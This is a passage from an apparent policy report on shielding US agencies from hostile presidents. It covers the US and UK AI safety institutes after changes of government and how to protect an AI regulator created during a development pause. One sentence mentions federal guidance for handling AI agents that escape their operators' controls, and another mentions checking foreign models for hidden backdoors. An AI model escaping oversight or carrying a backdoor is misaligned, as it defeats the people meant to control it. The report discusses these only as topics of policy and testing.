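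Congress can still limit a board through procedure. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum, or more than a bare majority for a decision, so that the president's party could not act alone. Both rules can stop a hostile board from repealing its predecessors' work. They can also stop the agency from doing anything, which helps a president who wants it idle.

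### Fees and other outside money

Funding from outside the yearly budget protects an agency best when Congress fails to pass that budget. The Patent and Trademark Office, which runs on applicants' fees, stayed open on its reserves through the 43-day shutdown of late 2025. Such funding protects an agency much less against its own leaders. Bank premiums fund the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, yet in April 2025 the agency announced plans to cut its staff by about 20%. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was vulnerable in the same way, because its director has to request the money.

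Fees can also give an agency defenders among the companies that pay them. The Food and Drug Administration charges makers of drugs and medical devices for reviewing their products. In February 2025 it dismissed probationary device reviewers. The device industry's trade association objected, and within about a week the agency was asking many of the reviewers to return. When the health department announced 3,500 further job cuts at the agency that March, it said product reviewers and inspectors would keep their jobs.

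Companies have a reason to defend reviewers, because they can't sell a new device until reviewers approve it. The same companies might have welcomed fewer inspectors, so the inspectors' exemption probably had other causes. Fees had not saved 18F, whose clients could do without it or buy similar work elsewhere. Charging fees may therefore matter less than whether the people who pay them need the agency to act.

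Trump has also weakened the exemption from White House budget review, the safeguard with one of the largest effects in Lewis's data. In an executive order of 18 February 2025, he directed the White House budget director to review independent regulators' spending and, where the law allows, adjust how they divide their money among activities. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. An agency may still send its own budget request to Congress, but the White House can influence how the agency spends what Congress provides.

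### Money that Congress approved and the president withheld

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 is meant to stop a president from cancelling an agency's appropriation without Congress's consent. In 2025 the administration got around it in two ways.

The Trump administration won one cancellation by a vote in July 2025, when Congress cancelled about $9 billion at Trump's request, most of it for foreign aid. The total included $1.1 billion for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to radio and television stations. Congress had long funded the corporation two years ahead to shield it from political pressure. That funding had needed 60 votes to pass the Senate, but the 1974 Impoundment Control Act allowed a simple majority to cancel it. A week after the cancellation, the corporation announced that it was closing.

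The other method, which needed no vote, was to withhold money until it expired. In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The act let him withhold the money for 45 days, and it would expire before then, when the fiscal year ended. GAO considers this illegal. A district judge ordered the administration to spend the money, but on 26 September the Supreme Court let it withhold about $4 billion because it thought the act probably barred the aid groups from suing.

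If private groups can't sue, enforcement depends largely on GAO, whose head may sue under the act. GAO found several unlawful withholdings in 2025, including at Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, but it did not sue that year. The Supreme Court's order was temporary and did not declare the manoeuvre lawful, but that made no practical difference to the groups waiting for that year's money.

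### Tenure for senior staff

Tenure protects individual employees and, through them, an agency's expertise. The administration has started to remove it, beginning with senior employees. On 5 February 2026 OPM issued a final rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career employees who influence policy. Employees in this category serve at will, so they lose the right to challenge or appeal a dismissal.

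OPM estimated that the rule would cover about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the workforce (Luhby, 2026, *Trump administration plans to reclassify 50,000 federal workers*). The order Trump signed on 3 June reclassified only about 8,000. Officials said about 97% of these were at or above GS-15, near the top of the federal pay scale (The Spokesman-Review, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 senior federal workers*). Agencies had one week to make the change (Wagner, 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*).

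The roughly 8,000 people who lost protection are about 0.4% of federal staff, but a list that size could include most of the senior experts at a small technical agency. FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* reports that the list includes several chief information officers and other posts in data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence.

OPM argues that managers find it very hard to remove people who perform badly or deliberately obstruct the president's orders. Kupor said that employees may hold any political views and that there would be no loyalty test. Unions reply that employees who can be fired without a stated cause will stop reporting waste and abuse. Both could be right, since the same rule makes it easier to dismiss both obstructive officials and honest ones. No count of dismissals under the new schedule seems to exist yet.

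The lawsuits against the new rule depend partly on an exception in the civil service statute, which removes appeal rights from posts that the president classes as confidential or policy-making. Governments had traditionally used that exception for political appointees. Trump first applied it to career staff in 2020, and Biden reversed that policy and added a protective rule in 2024. The new rule rescinded Biden's rule after less than two years. A protection that exists only in OPM's regulations is therefore unlikely to outlast a hostile president's first term.

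The administration has also claimed that the Constitution lets the president ignore the civil service statute. Jesse Furman, a federal district judge in New York, rejected that claim in October 2026, writing that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (quoted in Wagner 2026, *Judge*). Higher courts may disagree. *Slaughter* left open whether its reasoning extends to ordinary civil servants, and the dissenters complained about this.

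### An appeal board without enough members

Tenure gives employees little protection if nobody can enforce it. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) needs two of its three members to decide a case. Without that quorum, its administrative judges can still issue initial decisions, but an agency that loses can appeal to the full board, and the case then waits until the board has enough members.

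After Trump dismissed Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board in February 2025, a court reinstated her. In early March she signed the order that temporarily reinstated the Department of Agriculture's probationary employees. By April higher courts had suspended her own reinstatement, and the board lost its quorum. In May the Supreme Court kept her out while the case continued. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court reasoned that letting a dismissed official use executive power posed a greater risk than keeping a wrongly dismissed one from her job. The Senate confirmed a new member in October, restoring the board's quorum after about six months.

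The board had earlier gone much longer without a quorum, from January 2017 to March 2022, because the Senate confirmed nobody to fill its vacancies. About 3,800 cases piled up. No contested dismissal caused that gap, so removal protection would not have prevented it. Letting members stay until their successors arrived, with no time limit, might have prevented it, although a president can now dismiss those members too.

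### What the courts stopped

Judges have protected agencies in some cases and let the cuts proceed in others. In May 2025 Susan Illston, a federal district judge in San Francisco, blocked large layoffs at about 20 departments and agencies under Executive Order 14210. On 8 July the Supreme Court lifted her injunction, with only Justice Jackson dissenting. The Court held that the order itself was probably lawful, since it told agencies to plan cuts within the law, but the Court expressed no view on any agency's actual plan. Three days later the State Department laid off more than 1,300 people.

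The reasoning left room to challenge individual plans, but the next challenge to reach the Supreme Court did no better. States and unions argued that the Department of Education could not perform its legal duties after dismissing nearly 1,400 people. On 14 July the court voted 6–3 to let the layoffs go ahead, although a similar argument has so far protected most of the CFPB's remaining staff. The majority gave no reasons, so it is unclear why the outcomes differ. They may reflect differences in the two founding acts, the groups that sued, or the judges who happened to hear each case.

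Timing probably also matters, since judges stopped the CFPB and shutdown layoffs before most of the affected people had left the payroll. *Cook* may help officials who sue early, because it confirms that judges can sometimes keep a dismissed official in office during a lawsuit. But the official must first show that the dismissal was probably unlawful, which most heads of regulatory agencies can't do after *Slaughter*.

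### Do the estimates from 1946–1997 still apply?

Lewis estimated how well safeguards protected agencies between 1946 and 1997, when presidents mostly accepted those safeguards. No president in that period dismissed the opposing party's members across many commissions or moved thousands of career staff into at-will posts. Some of the protection he found may therefore have come from presidents' restraint, which has since ended.

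The estimate for fixed terms is now the least reliable, because it was already the weakest and the terms it described usually came with removal protection. The estimate for party limits also depended on presidents leaving members of the other party in place. The estimate for creation by statute is more likely to hold, since the president still cannot formally abolish a statutory agency without Congress. But Lewis's data do not capture hollowing out, so even a correct estimate would miss much of the damage done since 2025.

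One reason to keep the old results is that agencies in Lewis's data were also at greater risk under unified government, and Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress throughout 2025 and 2026. Congress canceled the broadcasting money and cut the CFPB's funding cap, though it could have refused to do either. Some of what looks like new presidential power may be an old pattern, in which agencies suffer when no branch wants to defend them.

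The Congress that meets in January 2027 will help distinguish between the two explanations. If insulated agencies regain money and staff once Democrats control both chambers, the old pattern will look like the better guide. If the president can keep shrinking them against Congress's wishes, estimates from the last century will be of little use to anyone designing an agency now.

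## What has happened to government AI bodies when power changed hands?

The American and British AI safety institutes, the best-known government bodies for testing advanced AI, were both founded in November 2023 and have since gone through a change of government. Both are still open as of December 2026, under new names. Neither was created by statute, so a new government could have closed either one as quickly as 18F or Australia's Climate Commission were closed.

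### An institute built on an executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, which gave the Commerce Department several new duties. That week the department announced that it would set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. The announcement tied the institute to the president's order and cited no statute (Department of Commerce, 2023). The institute was to help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers test environments for studying AI's risks.

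The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from Biden's White House staff, where she had helped design the order, according to the Department of Commerce. The department reported that by the order's first anniversary, the institute had a staff, as well as a research consortium with about 280 members. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

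When Trump took office, the institute appeared at least as exposed as 18F. It was 14 months old, a Biden appointee ran it, and the Republican platform had promised to repeal the executive order behind it.

### What the change of president removed

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The revocation did not close the institute, because the Commerce Department had set it up through NIST and could keep it without the order. Kelly left in February 2025.

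The mass dismissals of probationary employees came next, and many of the institute's staff were recent hires. News reports that month said NIST was preparing to dismiss nearly 500 people. The final number was far smaller. The whole Commerce Department dismissed only about 140 probationary employees outside the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and reports at the time put NIST's share at about 70. There seems to be no public count of how many of them worked at the institute.

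The institute received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The change of president led to the loss of the institute's founding order, its director and perhaps some of its staff, but it did not reduce the budget.

### Two new names

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The center stayed inside NIST with six tasks, including helping industry write voluntary standards, making voluntary testing agreements with developers, and evaluating models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and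 biological or chemical weapons.

Some of the six tasks had a new emphasis. The center was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad. The list no longer mentioned the authentication of AI-generated content or used the word "safety".

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie wrote that the core mission had continued under a new name. MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to make the center permanent. The lists of tasks support both readings, since the center kept its security testing while its stated purpose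 moved closer to promoting the industry.

The testing agreements survived with changes. In 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the center had renegotiated to follow Lutnick's directives.

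The second renaming changed much less. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the center's new name, lists the same six tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

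### A center without a permanent head

No law protects the center's director, and in 2026 the post changed hands repeatedly. Collin Burns lost it in April, within days of his appointment, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, an official from Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also run the center since then.

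By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. In November, two former officials said the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The account rests on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

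The center still publishes some guidance. On 16 October it released ten practices, written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, for handling AI agents that escape their operators' controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the practices are voluntary. They are also general advice to developers, which can't replace test results on a named model.

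The center's place in the government has also become less certain since Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names four leaders, none of them from the Commerce Department or NIST. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which makes the report due around the start of February 2027. The force could recommend giving the center a larger role or moving its work elsewhere.

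### Bills to make the center permanent

Members of both parties have tried to establish the center in law. A Senate committee approved one version of the bill by voice vote in 2024, and four senators, two from each party, reintroduced it on 26 February 2026 as the Future of AI Innovation Act, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The bill would also restore some of the lost work on AI-generated content by requiring NIST to develop standards for detecting and watermarking such content.

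The main sponsor in the House, California Republican Jay Obernolte, said it was "unhealthy" for "every successive administration" to create a new agency for the same work, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that a statute was an important part of the administration's AI agenda. In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a much broader AI bill that would authorise $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

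A narrower bill, H.R. 9363, has advanced further. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved it on 25 June, and FedScoop reports that the vote was unanimous. The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the center would need.

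None of these proposals seems to have become law by early December, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Despite broad approval, the center has not become a priority. Democrats will hold 56 seats to the Republicans' 44 in the next Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so they will probably still need Republican votes to end debate on a bill.

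A statute would stop a commerce secretary from closing the center by memo, but the center would still depend on yearly appropriations, as the Office of Technology Assessment did. The sponsors describe the center's standards as voluntary, so a future director could do very little and still comply with the statute.

### Britain's institute under Labour

The British institute had an easier change of government. It grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Labour won the election of 4 July 2024 and could have closed the institute without a vote in Parliament.

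Labour did not object to the institute's work. Its manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and ministers later said they would establish the institute in law, but then delayed the bill. The institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on, and developers continued to give the institute access to their models. In late 2024 the institute worked with its American counterpart to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

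The new Labour government was willing to drop other AI projects it inherited from the Conservatives, at least expensive ones. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of Conservative commitments, mostly for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and other computing power for AI research, and said the previous government had never funded them.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Much of its work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons had begun under its old name.

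| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Change of government | January 2025 | July 2024 |
| Leadership | Director left within weeks | Chair stayed |
| Testing agreements | Renegotiated, then extended to more companies | Access to models continued |
| Name | Changed in 2025 and 2026 | Changed in 2025 |
| Purpose | Security, standards and competition with foreign models | Security, with more work on crime |
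| Yearly budget | $10 million, unchanged | About eight times the US budget |

### Why did both survive?

Small size is the weakest explanation for the American center's survival. Closing a $10 million center would save little money, but 18F and the Climate Commission were also small, and both were closed. The British institute, which had about eight times the American center's budget according to the Associated Press, survived with less disruption.

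A security mission better explains why the institutes survived, because it gave both governments work they could keep while dropping subjects they disliked. But each government had kept its institute for months before adding the security label, so the label may be as much a result of survival as a cause. The mission also brings competition from the NSA, which now has its own Super Intelligence Security Center that worked on the October guidance. An administration that treats AI testing as intelligence work might prefer to do it there.

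How useful each body was to the new government explains more of the details of what happened to it. Labour was planning AI legislation and needed people who understood the models. The Trump administration wanted to know how Chinese models compared with American ones, and the center has since evaluated several, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST reports that the center also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI systems that the government might buy. Most of this work came after the decision to keep the center, but Lutnick's list of tasks shows that he expected it.

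Usefulness would probably not have saved the institutes if powerful people had wanted them gone, as they did 18F. The American institute had industry support instead. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that OpenAI has asked for the center to receive more money and support, and that a software trade association backs the Senate bill. The best explanation is therefore that the institutes survived because they were useful and lacked organised opponents, though two cases can't show how much each factor contributed.

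The two survivals do disprove the claim that only a statute can protect an agency. They say little about how much a statute helps, because two agencies could easily have survived this long by luck. Since their changes of government, the institutes have lasted about 4.3 years between them. Suppose each had faced the 13% yearly risk of termination estimated earlier for American agencies after a complete change of party control. The chance that both would still exist is:

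(1 − 0.13)^4.3 ≈ 0.55

Even at twice that yearly risk, the chance would be about 27%. This is a rough estimate because it treats the two bodies as independent and applies an American rate to Britain. It also counts the American center as a full survivor, although the center has lost its permanent head and much of its public output.

The larger limit is that neither body could compel a company to do anything. Developers could decline tests they disliked, so they had little reason to lobby for the institute's closure. Biden's order did require developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results, but the Commerce Department administered that requirement separately from the institute. The requirement ended when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, while the voluntary tests continued. Because he revoked the whole order at once, this does not prove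 that he objected to the reporting requirement in particular, but the Republican platform had attacked the order for holding back innovation.

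## How could an AI regulator built during a pause be protected?

The American and British institutes could only ask companies for access to their models, so few people had a reason to close them. A regulator that enforced a pause would make more enemies. Most of its staff might also have little job protection until the pause ended, because a pause of one or two years would last about as long as a federal probationary period. If Congress founded the regulator in mid-2027, it would be eighteen months old at the January 2029 inauguration and five and a half years old at the next one. Both are close to the ages at which American governments have most often terminated agencies.

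The regulator's opponents might even run it from the start. Any law creating it before 2029 would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress, and in either case his administration would make the first hires.

A government can dismiss an agency's staff, close the agency or stop its work, and can do any one of these without the others. Lewis notes that when American governments terminate an agency, they nearly always hand its functions to other bodies. This offers supporters of a pause little reassurance, because a department that promotes the AI industry could inherit the power to block dangerous models and never use it.

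### What Congress has proposed

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the broadest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

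*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, lists the department's tasks, such as monitoring models for dangerous capabilities and supervising their removal. It mentions no budget, staff numbers or protection against a hostile president. The bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Trump could veto it if the new Democratic majorities passed it.

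The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has sponsors from both parties. A new under secretary of commerce would license private organisations to check the largest developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would therefore give its strongest power to a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss.

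*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, mainly argues what its title states. It also notes that the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that the under secretary may raise this threshold but not lower it. This would let a hostile under secretary shrink the act's coverage, and would prevent even a supportive one from extending it if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

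U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models above the same threshold would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn has included the programme in a wider framework for AI legislation.

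The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no money for the programme. It bans developers from releasing advanced models unless they take part and supply what the energy secretary requests, so if the programme lost its staff and nobody requested anything, developers could comply by doing nothing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill does not end developers' duty to take part. Read literally, the bill would then ban every new advanced model, because nobody could take part in a programme that no longer existed. A court might well decide that the duty had ended too.

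Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bipartisan interest in such laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. A divided government might at least design a better-protected regulator. Lewis's *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design* re-estimates his models for agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Congress appeared more likely to insulate a new agency from the president when the opposing party held roughly 57% to 63% of House seats. For four of his five measures of insulation, however, Lewis could not rule out that divided government had no effect.

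### A thousand hires in two years

Suppose the regulator hires 1,000 people over 24 months and nobody leaves. If it hires evenly, 500 will have joined in the last 12 months, so half the staff will be on a one-year probation at month 24. If it hires 750 in the first nine months and the other 250 evenly over the next 15, only 200 (20%) will be on probation. Under a two-year probation, nearly everyone is exposed either way.

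A regulator founded in mid-2027 would be 18 months old at the 2029 inauguration, so early hiring would have had less time to take effect. If the first 750 people arrive at a steady pace, the regulator would then have 900 staff, 400 of them in their first year. The table also shows the effects of setting a six-month probation by statute and of filling 30% of posts throughout with people who keep the tenure they earned elsewhere.

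| Terms of hiring | Even hiring, month 18 | Early hiring, month 18 | Even hiring, month 24 | Early hiring, month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month probation | 33% | 11% | 25% | 10% |
| One-year probation | 67% | 44% | 50% | 20% |
| One-year probation, 30% tenured transfers | 47% | 31% | 35% | 14% |
| Two-year probation | 100% | 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Two-year probation, 30% tenured transfers | 70% | 70% | About 70% | About 70% |

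On its own, a six-month probation would leave 33% of staff exposed at the 2029 inauguration, while early hiring would leave 44%. By month 24, early hiring would leave slightly fewer exposed, 20% against 25%. In the competitive service, full appeal rights begin when probation ends, but in the excepted service most non-veterans get them only after two years of continuous service in similar posts, however short their trial period. For a shorter probation to work, the founding act would have to shorten that wait too. It would also have to count earlier service elsewhere, so that transferred specialists don't risk losing the tenure they brought, and make tenure automatic again at the end of probation.

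If the regulator hired early, it would be choosing more than 80 people a month before it had settled its rules, and tenure would make its hiring mistakes harder to correct. Transferring tenured staff could also harm the agencies they leave. The American testing center, for example, is so small that losing its specialists could end the testing it already does.

Tenure also protects staff less than the table might suggest. Layoffs can remove tenured staff, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) lost well over a third of its staff without completing a layoff. Early hiring mainly denies a hostile government its quickest way to remove staff, and it works only if the government in office when the agency is founded wants to hire.

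### Duties with dates

To protect the organisation, a founding act can require particular actions by particular dates. The House Science Committee text of H.R. 9363, one of the bills to make the testing center permanent, gives the Commerce Department 60 days to set it up. Another bill, H.R. 8516, requires this only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on BillSponsor. A government that disliked the center would have to break the law to miss the deadline in H.R. 9363, but under H.R. 8516 it could say that there was no money.

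Courts can order an agency to do what it has unlawfully failed to do, but in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) the Supreme Court limited this to specific actions that the law requires. A duty to test every model above a threshold and publish the result within 60 days would probably be specific enough, while a duty to "oversee frontier AI" would almost certainly be too vague. A temporary court order based on the CFPB's mandatory duties has so far kept most of its remaining staff in their jobs.

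The drawback is that a test Congress writes into law in 2027 may be useless by 2029, and the staff would still have to run it. Congress could set the deadline and leave the method to the regulator, but a hostile agency head could then meet the deadline with a superficial two-page report.

Someone also has to sue before a court can act. A company waiting for a decision has an obvious injury, but a citizen who fears a dangerous model may not have standing. Judges would therefore hear more complaints that the regulator was too slow than that it was too lax.

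### Money for the whole pause

Congress could appropriate several years of the regulator's budget at the start and make the money available until spent. The foreign aid that Trump withheld in 2025 lapsed because it had an expiry date, and this money would have none. A president could still withhold it, and Congress could cancel it by a simple majority, as it did with the advance funding for public broadcasting. Congress would also give up its yearly chance to correct a regulator that spent badly.

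Fees would work less well for an AI regulator than for the patent office. Companies would submit few models for review during a pause, so the regulator would need a recurring charge, perhaps on large computing clusters. A handful of companies would pay most of it, so the regulator might hesitate to offend any of them.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw US savings banks, shows the risk of funding a regulator through industry fees. Its money came from the institutions it supervised, many of which could choose a different regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched to it, and critics said the office had offered lighter oversight to win the business. It also supervised Washington Mutual, the largest American bank to fail in the financial crisis, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office. An AI regulator could avoid the worst of this problem if it were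 funded by a levy that companies could not escape by changing regulators, though it would still depend on a few large payers.

### Who else could do the work?

If several bodies hold the power to regulate, opponents have to defeat more than one of them. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and to enforce civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). States took over part of the CFPB's work after 2025, so this kind of backup has some record of success.

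However, Congress may weaken the states in the same package. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft from which the FRONTIER Act came would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, a period Congress could extend. Federal rules would displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If a later president hollowed out the federal office, the states could no longer use their own laws to fill the gap. Congress could avoid this by letting state laws take effect again whenever the federal regulator fails to perform its statutory duties.

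Dividing the work among federal agencies offers less protection, because one president controls them all and companies can exploit the gaps between them. The president does not control foreign governments. The European Union already imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models there, regardless of US policy. But no foreign regulator can inspect an American data centre without permission, and presidents have left international agreements without a vote in Congress. Every extra regulator also adds paperwork for companies and competes for the same few specialists.

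### Giving companies a reason to defend it

A regulator is also safer if companies cannot do business without it. Early in 2017, the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission both lacked enough members to decide cases. The MSPB, whose decisions matter mostly to federal employees, waited five years for a quorum. Companies could not build major new interstate gas pipelines without the energy commission's approval, so the industry pressed for new members, and the Senate restored the quorum in six months. The president and the Senate majority leader were the same in both cases, though the energy commission also had more supporters in Congress.

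Demand from companies is not always enough to protect an agency. The Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American exports, lacked a quorum from 2015 to 2019 and could not approve deals above $10 million, although Boeing and General Electric wanted them. The bank's opponents in the Senate thought it should lend less, so the lack of a quorum suited them. But if companies needed a licence to release an AI model, an idle regulator would block new releases, which is the opposite of what opponents of AI regulation would want.

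This kind of support matters even more in a country like Britain, where one parliamentary majority can rewrite any law. Lewis cites Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell's argument that politicians in two-party parliamentary systems protect a policy by delivering its benefits early, spreading them widely and organising the people who receive them.

Protecting a regulator built during a pause is difficult because the main benefit of a pause is a disaster that does not happen. The regulator could offer a more tangible benefit from the start, such as certificates for existing models that insurers and government buyers would accept. It would then be under pressure to issue them quickly. Companies might also defend the people who sign certificates but stay silent when a government dismisses the inspectors.

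### If the regulator cannot act

A law can protect a regulator's function even if the organisation stops working, by keeping a restriction in force until the regulator lifts it. Under a 1938 American law, a company could generally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Since 1962, the agency has had to approve the drug first. But a company can still usually begin a clinical trial 30 days after filing its plans unless the agency stops it. If a government removed the FDA's staff, trials could start without review, but no new drug could lawfully reach the market.

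The AI proposals differ in a similar way. The Sanders–Casar bill would require approval before release, as drug law has since 1962. The waiting period Amodei outlined is closer to the rule for drug trials, because it would presumably run out if no agency was there to extend it.

Even the Sanders–Casar pause ends once the new department is running and has made rules, so a hostile secretary could end it by publishing weak rules. Sanders' earlier bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would instead stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law on AI safeguards. This would prevent officials from lifting the ban, but also from adjusting it if it worked badly.

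Such a rule could deter a government from closing the regulator, or it could provoke Congress to repeal the rule. In the case of drugs, it has mostly deterred closure. Companies that wanted faster decisions had little to gain from an FDA without reviewers, and in 1992 they accepted fees that paid for more reviewers. AIDS activists who surrounded the agency's headquarters in 1988 wanted quicker access to treatments but did not demand an end to drug approval.

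Congress has made exceptions when the public wanted a particular product. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because a 1958 law prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Many dieters and people with diabetes protested, and within months Congress suspended the ban but left the FDA and the 1958 law in place. It kept renewing the suspension until the danger to humans looked doubtful.

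An AI regulator might have less industry support during a pause than the FDA has. The FDA approves dozens of new drugs in a typical year, so drug companies have something to lose if it closes. If an AI regulator approved nothing for two years, AI companies would have much less reason to want it staffed and a strong reason to seek its repeal. Foreign competition also adds more pressure in AI than in drugs. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call.

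The continuing restriction is therefore likely to deter closure of the regulator once approvals have begun, but more likely to provoke repeal before then. Repeal would still usually need 60 votes in the Senate. Congress could reduce the pressure for repeal by not restricting existing models and by letting developers seek approval for less dangerous new ones early in the pause.

A president can also leave the restriction in place and not enforce it. In 2024 Congress barred app stores from carrying the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the ban took effect on 19 January 2025. The next day Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the ban, and he extended the order repeatedly while he arranged a sale. Companies that rely on such an order take a risk, because a later government can generally seek civil penalties for five years, but Apple and Google were carrying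 TikTok again within a month.

A continuing restriction protects the public when the agency cannot make decisions, but it offers almost no protection if a hostile head approves every application. Outsiders would struggle to challenge those approvals in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that a group of doctors had no standing to challenge the FDA's decisions to make the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get.

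### Rebuilding after a hostile government

Some protections would make the damage easier to repair, since opponents may win for a while. The law creating the regulator could require it to deposit its test methods, results and inspection records with the National Archives, Congress's auditors or a partner government. The law could also give dismissed staff the right to return. Federal rules have long given people who lose their jobs in a reduction in force (RIF) priority for rehiring, but usually for no more than two years. An AI regulator's staff would need a right that lasted longer than a four-year presidency and covered people dismissed during probation.

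Australia's Climate Change Authority shows that a later government can rebuild an agency if the law that created it is still in force. The National Science Foundation got back nearly all its dismissed probationary employees in two weeks. But AI specialists may be harder to get back after four years, because companies pay them far more than the government does and the models they knew how to test would be obsolete.

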